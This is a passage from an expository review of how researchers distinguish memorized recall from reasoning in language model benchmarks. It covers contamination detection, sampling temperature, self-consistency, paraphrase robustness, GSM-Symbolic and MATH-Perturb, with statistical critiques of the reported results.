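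That is a serious weakness in a contamination detector, but a less serious one in a recall detector. The model that answered 42 had seen the solution but could not recite it, so the lack of repetition correctly indicated that it was not reciting. Perplexity and Min-k% Prob are better here for checking whether a benchmark leaked, but neither directly tests whether a particular answer came from recall.

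Sela's results provide little evidence about false alarms. Peakedness was close to zero on clean problems, but models this weak could hardly have produced confident solutions of their own. Sela also cautions against extrapolating to larger models. Even a small add-on to a 7-billion-parameter model has about 4 million trainable parameters, compared with 98,000 for the smallest model in these experiments. This difference may explain why CDD did better in the original tests.

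### When memorized solutions fall apart

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set has 5,000 problems with written solutions. At temperature zero, models that had seen up to 10 copies did about as badly as models that had seen none, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped to near the maximum.

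The researchers then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. In both cases, scores fell to the level of the clean models, and no reported result exceeded 0.04%. The models had evidently learned to continue particular passages of text, since they failed even when a rewording left the answer unchanged.

The gains also disappeared at high temperatures. Scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. At a temperature of 1, some heavily contaminated models scored a fortieth of what they had scored at zero, while models with little contamination lost about half of their very low scores. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. In the largest model, with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

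A recited solution is fragile because the model has to get every token right. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a survival process. They measure the loss at each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token when all the earlier ones are correct. For most of their models, the loss at position t roughly follows

loss(t) = E + A × t^(−α)

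E is the part of the loss that never goes away, A is the size of the part that shrinks as the solution continues, and α is how fast it shrinks. Adding up the losses over a solution of T tokens gives the approximate probability of reciting all of it:

P(T) = exp(−E(T − 1) − (A / (1 − α)) × (T^(1−α) − 1))

The formula has three regimes. The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not come from the experiments.

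| Regime | Example values | Recites 100 tokens | Recites 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially fast decoherence: E is above zero | E = 0.05, A = 0 | 0.7% | 0.0000002% |
| Brittle memorization: E is near zero, α is at most 1 | E = 0, A = 0.1, α = 0.5 | 17% | 2% |
| Deterministic lock-in: E is near zero, α is above 1 | E = 0, A = 0.1, α = 2 | 91% | 91% |

The calculation behind CDD uses a constant loss of 0.05, which gives every token a probability of about 0.95. Under lock-in, the model becomes more certain as it generates the answer, quickly enough that extra length hardly matters.

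Temperature can move a model from one regime to another. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that sampling at temperature τ changes the exponent from α to about α/τ. A model with an α of 0.8 would have an effective exponent of 1.6 (lock-in) at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.8 (brittle memorization) at a temperature of 1. The same memorized solution can therefore be stable at one temperature and break down at another. CDD samples at 0.8, where scores in these experiments were already falling, so it could miss some solutions that a model reproduces perfectly at temperature zero.

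Schaeffer and colleagues call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum", but their experiments had no capable model to compare against. Without contamination, their models solved essentially nothing, and they could become confident about a solution only by memorizing it. Schaeffer and colleagues extrapolate that a clean model of this kind would have a loss of 3.594 per token on the MATH test set even with unlimited computing power, equivalent to a typical token probability of about 3%. With 316 copies of the test set in the training data, the loss would fall to 0.0347, equivalent to a probability of about 97%.

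A frontier model can be confident because it memorized a solution, because it can solve the problem, or for both reasons. Bigger models are better at both memorizing and solving problems, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments could not observe how the two interact. GPT-3, released in 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the largest model in their study. The number of copies that matters may also differ, since the benefit of the leaked questions faded when they kept training contaminated models on fresh text. Experiments with small models can show that recall can produce low entropy, but not how often low entropy in a frontier model comes from recall.

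### Different solutions with the same answer

It matters whether the wording repeats or only the final answer does. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write 40 solutions to each problem, at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, and took the most common answer. This method, which they call self-consistency, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%.

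In one of their problems, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. PaLM's greedy output subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled solution calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. CDD would detect little repetition between these two samples, even though they agree on the correct answer.

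Agreement between different solutions is evidence that their answer is right, because wrong solutions tend to give different answers. Suppose each solution has a 60% chance of being right and a 10% chance of giving each of four wrong answers. Two independent solutions are both right with probability 0.36 and share a wrong answer with probability 0.04, so when they agree, their answer is right 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that agreement among samples was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. But samples from one model are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

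Varied solutions are also evidence against one kind of recall, since a model that had stored a single solution text to Henry's problem would be unlikely to produce two different calculations. The model might still have stored the answer 25 and written different justifications for it, or have stored several methods for problems about distances. In an example from Wang and colleagues, PaLM correctly answered that Albany, Georgia is not the most populous US Albany, but one of its samples supported this with slightly wrong population figures, so the written steps can't be fully trusted.

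Semantic entropy likewise compares samples by meaning instead of wording. Farquhar and colleagues tested how well it predicts wrong answers, mostly to factual questions but also to math word problems. Across 30 combinations of model and task, it had an average AUROC of 79%, compared with 69% for entropy that treats each wording separately. Answers with a stable meaning were therefore more likely to be right, but that does not show how the model produced them. In one example, a model repeatedly named Portugal as the country whose national music is fado. The model must have recalled this, since it can't be calculated, and recall is the right way to answer such a question.

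### Low entropy and correctness

Stable answers can also be wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied questions on which a model's greedy output was wrong and 15 further samples, at a temperature of 0.5, all meant the same thing. On trivia and science questions, semantic entropy separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 36% to 54%, compared with 82% to 92% for errors that varied between samples. The low scores are largely a result of selecting errors that didn't vary in meaning.

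Tan and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. As models improve, consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of those that remain. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data might cause these errors, but they did not test this. The consistent errors were mostly specific to one model. The larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Comparing models may therefore reveal errors that repeated sampling of one model cannot.

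A model can also give correct, low-entropy answers that it is unlikely to have memorized. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) generated random soccer shootouts with altered rules, such as a point for every miss, and asked models who won. In a side experiment with six models from OpenAI and Google, lower average entropy went with higher accuracy, and wrong answers often had higher entropy than right ones. If low entropy had mostly come from reciting the usual rules of soccer, low-entropy answers should have been wrong more often when those rules no longer applied.

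This evidence is only suggestive. The correlation was weaker when the prompt included three solved examples, and Albright and colleagues consider the analysis inconclusive. The analysis also pools different models and rules, so the correlation may arise partly because weaker models are both less accurate and less certain.

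## What does it show when an answer survives rewording?

Repeated sampling tests a single wording of a question. An evaluator can also edit the question without changing its correct answer, by paraphrasing it, renaming the people in it, reordering its sentences, adding an irrelevant detail or changing the layout. The baker could become a florist, or the problem could mention that the oven is ten years old, and the answer would still be 22. With the probabilities assumed earlier, an answer that survives such an edit hardly changes the odds between recall and reasoning. Researchers often draw stronger conclusions from both changed and unchanged answers.

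### Two opposite inferences

When a model's accuracy drops after a rewording, people often infer that the model had relied on the surface wording. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) describes this sensitivity to irrelevant changes in the input as the usual argument that language models don't reason. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) reports that even advanced models did substantially worse on logically equivalent rewrites of logic problems than on the originals, and treats this as a fundamental failure to capture logical structure.

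If a model answers consistently across paraphrases, a correct answer to one wording may indicate that it understands the problem, as Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) suggest in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* But the model could also be applying a stored method, or recalling a stored answer if its training data contained the same problem in different words.

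A model can answer consistently when a question is reworded even if it makes almost no use of the question. Srikanth and colleagues tested a simple classifier that uses only words and short phrases. On questions about which of two explanations was more plausible, its consistency was 100% but its accuracy was 52.4%, little better than guessing.

A drop in accuracy after rewording can also mislead, because logically equivalent questions can differ in difficulty. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 families of equivalent questions, such as whether cats are mammals and the same question with a double negation. The inconsistency came from rewrites with many negations, not from surface rephrasing. A model that loses track of two negations has made a logical error, but this doesn't show that it recalled its answer to the plain question.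 Srikanth and colleagues compare the problem to testing a child with a story about 7 + 7. A wrong answer may mean that the child can't add, or only that the child misunderstood the story.

### Exam questions in new words

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models on 100 questions from six subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. GPT-4o rewrote each question twice, once as a paraphrase in entirely different words and once as an indirect version that described key people or things instead of naming them, such as "the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation" for Lincoln.

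| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Reddy and Karmakar attribute the average drop of seven points to reliance on familiar wording, since a model that only reasoned would show no drop. However, an indirect question also requires the model to identify the president first, and this extra step could lower scores. The paraphrases don't add this step, and scores still fell by five points, but any mistakes GPT-4o made in writing them would also lower scores.

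If recall caused the drops, they should be larger on questions the models are more likely to have seen. To measure exposure, Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for 513 other MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as exposed if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. 13.8% of the questions met this standard.

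Reddy and Karmakar's figures don't support their claim that accuracy fell most in the most exposed fields. Law and ethics had the largest drops, at 19.8 points each, but the most exposed category was science, technology, engineering and math (18.1%), and the least exposed was the humanities (10.3%), which includes ethics. Accuracy in history, also in the humanities, fell by only 2.1 points. Reddy and Karmakar link law and ethics to exposure through the rates for neighboring subjects, such as accounting (44.4%) and philosophy (66.7%). None of the six subjects they reworded is among the 15 most exposed. A better test would compare the drops for exposed and unexposed questions within the same subject.

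Average accuracy on the original questions is also inconsistent, at 61.5% across models but 66.0% across subjects, although both averages should cover the same answers. The likely cause is the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on these questions. They are the only scores in the table that don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 96, so they may come from a different set of questions. If the figures by subject are right, the two models together answered about 69% of the original questions and 54% of the indirect versions correctly. In that case, the apparent finding that rewording didn't lower GPT-4o's accuracy is probably an error.

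### Which edits cause the drops?

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, applied several kinds of edits to the same 100 problems from GSM8K, at five levels of severity. Automatic checks rejected 1,200 of the 5,673 generated tests. The table shows results for the edits that preserve the answer. All scores except those in the first row are accuracy weighted by how much of the text each edit changed.

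| Edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Typos and other noise | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| New layout | 99% | 95% | 81% | 73% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Extra background | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

Golsefid defines collapse as accuracy below 80% of a model's score on the original problems. No model collapsed under paraphrasing or layout changes, even at the highest level. GPT-4o-mini collapsed when irrelevant sentences were added, even at the lowest level. Phi4-mini, a weaker model, lost no accuracy from irrelevant sentences but collapsed under noisy text.

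GPT-4o-mini lost about 3 points under paraphrasing and 21 when irrelevant sentences were added. The larger drop probably came from distraction rather than failed recall, because a model that depended on familiar wording should have more trouble with a paraphrase, which replaces that wording, than with an added sentence, which leaves most of it in place.

The scores of all four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, which ranged from mild suggestions to commands that claimed an administrator's authority. But a model may obey such a command even if it understands the problem. The stable scores are also inconclusive, because GSM8K has been public since 2021 and training data could easily contain reworded copies of its problems.

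Larger drops appear in the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a competition to predict from a model's internal activity whether its correct answer to an olympiad-level math problem will survive edits. The organizers list some examples to show that their edits can mislead strong models:

| Model | Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rephrased | 100% | 60% |
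| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typos | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | Names changed | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Irrelevant detail added | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Moved to a different setting | 60% | 10% |

Each row covers one chosen problem, and the three Qwen3.5 rows use the same one, so the figures show that such drops happen but not how common they are. Some of the drops could be partly luck. If each percentage comes from ten attempts, as the round numbers suggest, a model with a steady 45% chance of success would show a drop as large as Gemini's about 13% of the time. An evaluator who checked many combinations of problem, model and edit would find several such drops even if the edits had no effect.

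### Measuring consistency

An average score doesn't show whether a model fails the same problems in every wording or different problems each time. Srikanth and colleagues therefore measure paraphrastic consistency, P_C, the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model answers correctly, then

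P_C = the average over all problems of θ² + (1 − θ)²

They also calculate how much of the variation between right and wrong answers is due to wording by dividing the average of θ(1 − θ) by A(1 − A), where A is overall accuracy. The table shows three imaginary models, each tested on five wordings of each of five problems.

| Wordings answered correctly, by problem | Accuracy | P_C | Variation due to wording |
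|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 80% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5, 5, 5, 3, 2 | 80% | 0.81 | 60% |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 80% | 0.68 | 100% |

The first model can solve four of the problems but not the fifth. The last can apparently solve all five, though it fails on one wording of each.

Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense problems. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, answered 81.5% of the questions about plausible explanations correctly. Its P_C, the probability that it gets two paraphrases of the same problem both right or both wrong, was 0.863. Together, these figures imply that wording accounted for about 45% of the variance in whether its answers were correct. On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent across machine-written paraphrases than human-written ones, and the machine-written ones stayed closer to the original text. A test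 that uses only machine-written paraphrases may therefore overstate a model's stability.

A stricter measure, full consistency, counts only the problems that a model gets right in every version. *InvariantBench* (Wasi, Khan and colleagues) tested 15 models on 1,200 problems, each written in four equivalent forms. Accuracy fell by 1–5% for strong models and by more than 10 percentage points for smaller ones. Full consistency was below 5% for most models and above 48% for the best. Humans scored above 98%, which suggests that few of the rewrites were ambiguous.

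But a model can have a small drop in accuracy and still have very low full consistency, since four correct answers are harder to get than one. If full consistency means answering all four forms correctly, a model with 83% accuracy on every form and independent errors would reach only 0.83⁴ = 47%, less than half the human score, even though its accuracy didn't drop.

*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) examines this effect by asking nine models whether mathematical statements are true or false. The main set had 50 theorems with about six rewordings each, and a model counted as consistent on a theorem only if it judged every version correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had 86% accuracy but only 50% consistency. DeepSeek V3 had 96.4% accuracy and 82% consistency.

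The first abstract of *FormInv* called the resulting 32-point gap in consistency "invisible to standard benchmarks". However, most of it follows from the accuracy figures. With independent errors over six paraphrases, the expected consistency would be

Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.86⁶ = 40%

DeepSeek V3: 0.964⁶ = 80%

In the current version, Thomas and Thomas shuffle each model's right and wrong answers among all the questions and recalculate its consistency. This alone produces a 40-point gap between the models, larger than the 32-point gap they observed. Actual consistency was about 9 points higher than in the shuffled data because errors clustered on particular theorems, as one would expect if some theorems are harder for a model than others. Haiku's 50% therefore doesn't mean it was unusually inconsistent for its accuracy.

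P_C is less affected by the number of paraphrases because it compares only two at a time. With 86% accuracy and independent errors, it would be 0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76 for either three or thirty paraphrases.

To compare models more fairly, Thomas and Thomas looked at the 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 changed its answer on at least one valid paraphrase for 4.7% of these theorems, and Haiku did so for 41.9%. This measure still grows with the number of paraphrases, so if changes were independent, a 9% chance per paraphrase would be enough to produce Haiku's figure. But the difference between the two models is large, and it reappeared in a larger set of 103 theorems. Sampling noise also doesn't explain it, because when the researchers asked each question eight times at a temperature of 0.7, nearly all of Haiku's changed answers were wrong in at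 least six of the eight samples.

One comparison hints that these failures could come from recall. For each theorem, Thomas and Thomas wrote a subtly false version, for example by dropping a necessary condition. Haiku judged every wording correctly for 82% of the false statements but only 50% of the true ones. A model that accepts statements because they look familiar would behave like this, since strange wording would make it reject some true theorems without making it accept false ones. A model that reasons imperfectly and answers "false" when unsure would also behave like this. Haiku couldn't write out its reasoning, because models without built-in reasoning were limited to 20 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which did reason first, still changed its answer on 18% of the theorems it had judged correctly in their original wording.

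The ranking of models also depends on the kind of rewording. When Thomas and Thomas swapped the sides of comparisons, for example rewriting √x ≥ 0 as 0 ≤ √x, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the time and GPT-4o never did. When they replaced terms with their definitions, GPT-4o failed 10% of the time and Sonnet failed 6%.

### When the paraphrase is wrong

All these measures assume that the correct answer has stayed the same. If someone rewords "sells 50 rolls" in the baker problem as "sells all but 50 rolls", the correct answer becomes 50, but the answer key still gives 22. A model that reads carefully then loses a point, while one that recites the old answer keeps it, even though the test was meant to detect recitation.

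Paraphrasing mistakes can be common. Thomas and Thomas had GPT-4o write their paraphrases and then audited 15 in which it had varied the logical connectives. Seven (47%) were wrong. For example, GPT-4o took the theorem that if a number divides both m and n, it also divides m + n, and rewrote it as the claim that a number divides a sum "exactly when" it divides each part. This is false, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. Several models correctly called the claim false and lost points. Without the seven faulty items, the failure rate for this type of paraphrase fell from 22% to about 11%.

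As a simple check for faulty paraphrases, Thomas and Thomas suggest flagging any that most models fail after answering the original correctly. This method flagged 4 of 129 paraphrases in MathCheck, an existing benchmark. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second to fourth out of four models, because it had given the expected answer to three of the four faulty paraphrases.

Model answers can't reveal a faulty paraphrase if they still match the expected answer. In one MathCheck problem, Grace weighs 125 and Alex weighs 2 less than four times as much, which is 498. The garbled paraphrase, read literally, makes Alex weigh 998. Thomas and Thomas found this error by hand, since the models still gave the original answer. The models may have recognized the problem and recalled its answer, or guessed what the clumsy sentence was supposed to mean.

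### When only the format changes

A model can also lose points for a correct answer. A scoring program that requires an exact match to "22" will reject "The baker has twenty-two rolls left". Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five small models on 150 requests with five rewordings each. Some requests called for a bare label or a single choice. When these were reworded, about 78% of responses no longer contained any of the permitted answers, often because the model had switched to conversational prose. An automatic scorer would count these as changed answers, though many may have reflected the same judgment.

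DeepSeek-R1's strange result on MMLU may have a similar cause. Its 29% on the original questions is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In a separate test by Reddy and Karmakar, in which models had to fill in a missing word, R1 scored exactly 0%, while the other five models scored between 50% and 62%. Reddy and Karmakar attribute the pattern to an unusual form of memorization, but a program that failed to read R1's answers properly would explain both results more simply.

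Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much the scoring method matters. They asked the same questions with 12 different sets of instructions. They first scored Gemma-2, a small Google model, by comparing the probabilities it gave to the answer options. On a set of science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts. When another language model graded Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

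Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artifact, but their human check supports a more limited conclusion. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong across the 12 prompts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was only 52%. Individual answers therefore still switched between right and wrong, as in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Kang, Baek and colleagues also found in *When Format Changes Meaning* that minor formatting changes altered the predictions of models as capable as GPT-4o.

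Using a language model as the judge adds uncertainty, because its verdicts may depend on the wording of the judging instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that evaluators need to measure this sensitivity separately. Hua and colleagues compared two judges on the science questions and got nearly the same scores from both, but the two could share a weakness.

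## What happens when a problem is edited so that its answer must change?

When an edit changes the correct answer, a model that recites the old one is wrong. Giving the old answer is therefore the most direct behavioral evidence of answer recall, and under the probabilities assumed earlier, it makes recall 95% likely.

A drop in accuracy alone is weaker evidence of recall than repeating the original answer, because wrong answers have many causes. The new numbers may be harder to multiply, the new problem may need an extra step, or the editor may have made a mistake in the answer key. A model that answers 34 when the baker sells 40 rolls has made an error, but it hasn't repeated the original answer of 22.

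### One problem under three edits

A problem from MATH shows what different edits can detect. Ten people sit around a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. What is the probability that the three sit next to each other? There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten. Ten of these are groups of neighbors, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. For N people, the same method gives

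probability = 6 / ((N − 1) × (N − 2))

Changing ten people to twelve changes the answer to 6/110 = 3/55 but not the method. *MATH-Perturb* made a deeper change by having the three present in a specific order and requiring the second presenter to sit next to both the first and the third. When the three sit together, only two of their six possible presenting orders put the person in the middle seat second, so the answer is a third of the original 1/12, or 1/36.

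| Version | Answer recall | Procedure recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Twelve people | 1/12 | 3/55 | 3/55 |
| Ten people, specific order | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/36 |
| Twelve people, specific order | 1/12 | 3/55 | 1/55 |

In the third row, both kinds of recall lead to 1/12 because the edit kept the number of people. If a model gives the old answer after such an edit, that is a sign of recall, but it doesn't show which kind. An edit that changes both the number and the method distinguishes all three processes.

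Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, answered the third version correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. The same model can fall back on a familiar solution in some attempts but not others.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known study of edited problems, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), mainly measured accuracy. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. Each variable has a permitted range, and extra conditions ensure that, for example, the answer is a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. In a further test, they added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer.

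| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8B (instruct) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers in a problem lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the drops. They also hypothesized that models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

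The smaller drops may be partly noise. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* objects that a score on 100 questions is imprecise. For Gemma2-9B, which solved 87 of the originals, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 92%, which just includes its average of 79.1% on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it striking that scores varied among the 50 versions of the test. But if each of 100 answers has an independent 79.1% chance of being right, the standard deviation is

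100 × √(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) = 4.1 percentage points

Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of only 3.0 points, so they varied less than this simple model predicts.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that someone who understands a grade-school problem should solve every version of it, so almost any variation counts against understanding. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as reasoning, since a model that follows the right steps but sometimes makes mistakes would produce this kind of variation.

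The new problems also had larger numbers. In one template, the task is to find the number of bouncy balls in a collection of toys. The original problem had 62 toys and an answer of 14, but the template allowed only totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200. An ICLR Blogposts article estimated from addition tests that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in this problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark, but it comes from only one template.

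Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma2-9B's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. They conclude that arithmetic is unlikely to explain the much larger drops on their harder variants. But at these rates, a solution with four calculations would have no arithmetic errors 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic, which could account for about 2 of the 8 points that Gemma2-9B lost between the two benchmarks.

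Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that gives each problem its own baseline difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change, even without correcting for testing 20 models at once. Half of those changes were no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the larger numbers in the edited problems. For two of the eight, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except patterns learned in training. The other 12 models may still have had real drops, because a comparison with only 100 original problems can easily miss a difference of a few points.

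### Newer models and irrelevant clauses

Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on GSM-Symbolic fell by only 1.3 points, from 97.9% to 96.6%, when Kutakh (2026) tested it on 1,000 pairs of original and modified problems in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*. The model solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the modified version in 5. If the pairs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But the pairs come from at most 100 templates, so a few templates could have caused most of the failures. Harder arithmetic is an unlikely cause, since accuracy still fell by 1.7 points when the model wrote a program and left the calculation to a computer.

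Apple published the modified problems from GSM-Symbolic before Haiku 4.5's training ended, although Kutakh describes them as never having been online. The model may have seen both the original and modified versions, so the small drop is not strong evidence that it solved either by reasoning.

The largest accuracy drops in GSM-Symbolic came from adding irrelevant clauses, which leave the correct answer unchanged. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65 points. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that similar phrases in the training data usually called for subtraction, which would make this a case of procedure recall.

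Another explanation is that the models treated the added clause as if it were there for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with added clauses, so Opus wrote new ones. Accuracy at first fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant. On those problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

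That filter may have been too strict. It rejected the clause "last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each", which a careful reader would probably ignore. If GPT-5.5 labels as ambiguous the same clauses that lead other models to answer incorrectly, the filter removes those failures along with the ambiguity. Opus also judged the clauses and kept 36% of them, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

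But ambiguity doesn't explain every mistake in the original study. One problem gave the current prices of some school supplies, mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now. o1-preview took 10% off the current prices. This looks like a stored response to the mention of a percentage, which is different from recalling an answer.

### Edits that break the old method

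*MATH-Perturb* provides the main evidence for procedure recall. Twelve PhD students edited 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways, both of which change the correct answer. The simple edits mostly change numbers and leave the original method usable. The hard edits also change little of the text, but the original method no longer works. A second annotator checked every problem. The table shows six of the 18 models, and its last two columns count each model's wrong answers that matched the original problem's answer.

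| Model | Original | Simple edits | Hard edits | Old answers, simple edits | Old answers, hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 0 of 14 errors | 9 of 60 errors |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 2 of 25 | 10 of 61 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 1 of 34 | 5 of 77 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 4 of 106 | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 6 of 116 | 13 of 171 |
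| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 13 of 191 | 18 of 251 |

o1-mini scored 16.49 points lower on the hard edits than on the simple ones. Compared with the originals, its drop was 15.8 points. The first three models lost almost nothing on the simple edits, so recalled answers can't explain much of their success on the originals. A stored method could, because it works on both.

The content of the errors is better evidence of procedure recall than their number. After inspecting 20 errors by hand, the researchers attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization. In those cases, the models had either assumed that the original conditions still held or applied the old technique without checking whether it fit. If the 40% held for all 60 of o1-mini's errors, memorization would account for 24 errors, or about 9% of the hard problems. If the 40% comes from 20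 of o1-mini's errors, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%.

One problem originally asked for every whole number n that satisfies an equation. The hard edit changed the equation and asked for only the smallest such n. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini found the solutions 10 and 13 and gave both, as the original wording would have required. It answered correctly in the other 15.

The researchers also gave models the old method by putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. On the simple edits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 58% to 83%. On the hard edits, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved. *MATH-Perturb* attributes such losses to models being misled by the example. Some may be due to chance, because o1-mini's answers vary between attempts. A second run without the example would show how many results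 change anyway. Overall, o1-mini scored 78.5% with the original solution and 76.0% with a random example from the same subject, so the original solution did no more harm than an unrelated one.

The newest of the 18 models dates from December 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to how often current models make such mistakes.

### Was the edited problem harder?

The hard edits are designed to require more difficult mathematics. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that they make the problems somewhat more complex. A model that reasons imperfectly would therefore do worse on them even if it had never seen the originals. To isolate the effect of memory, an evaluator needs edited problems that are as hard as the originals, or a way to measure how much difficulty the edits add.

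One way is to edit problems that a model trained on and problems that it didn't. If the edits add the same difficulty to both groups, then

effect of memory = drop on seen problems − drop on unseen problems

*MATH-Perturb* allows a rough version of this comparison. Of its 279 problems, 164 come from the part of MATH intended for training models and 115 from the part reserved for testing them. These are the results for the simple edits:

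| Model | Training problems: original | Training problems: edited | Test problems: original | Test problems: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
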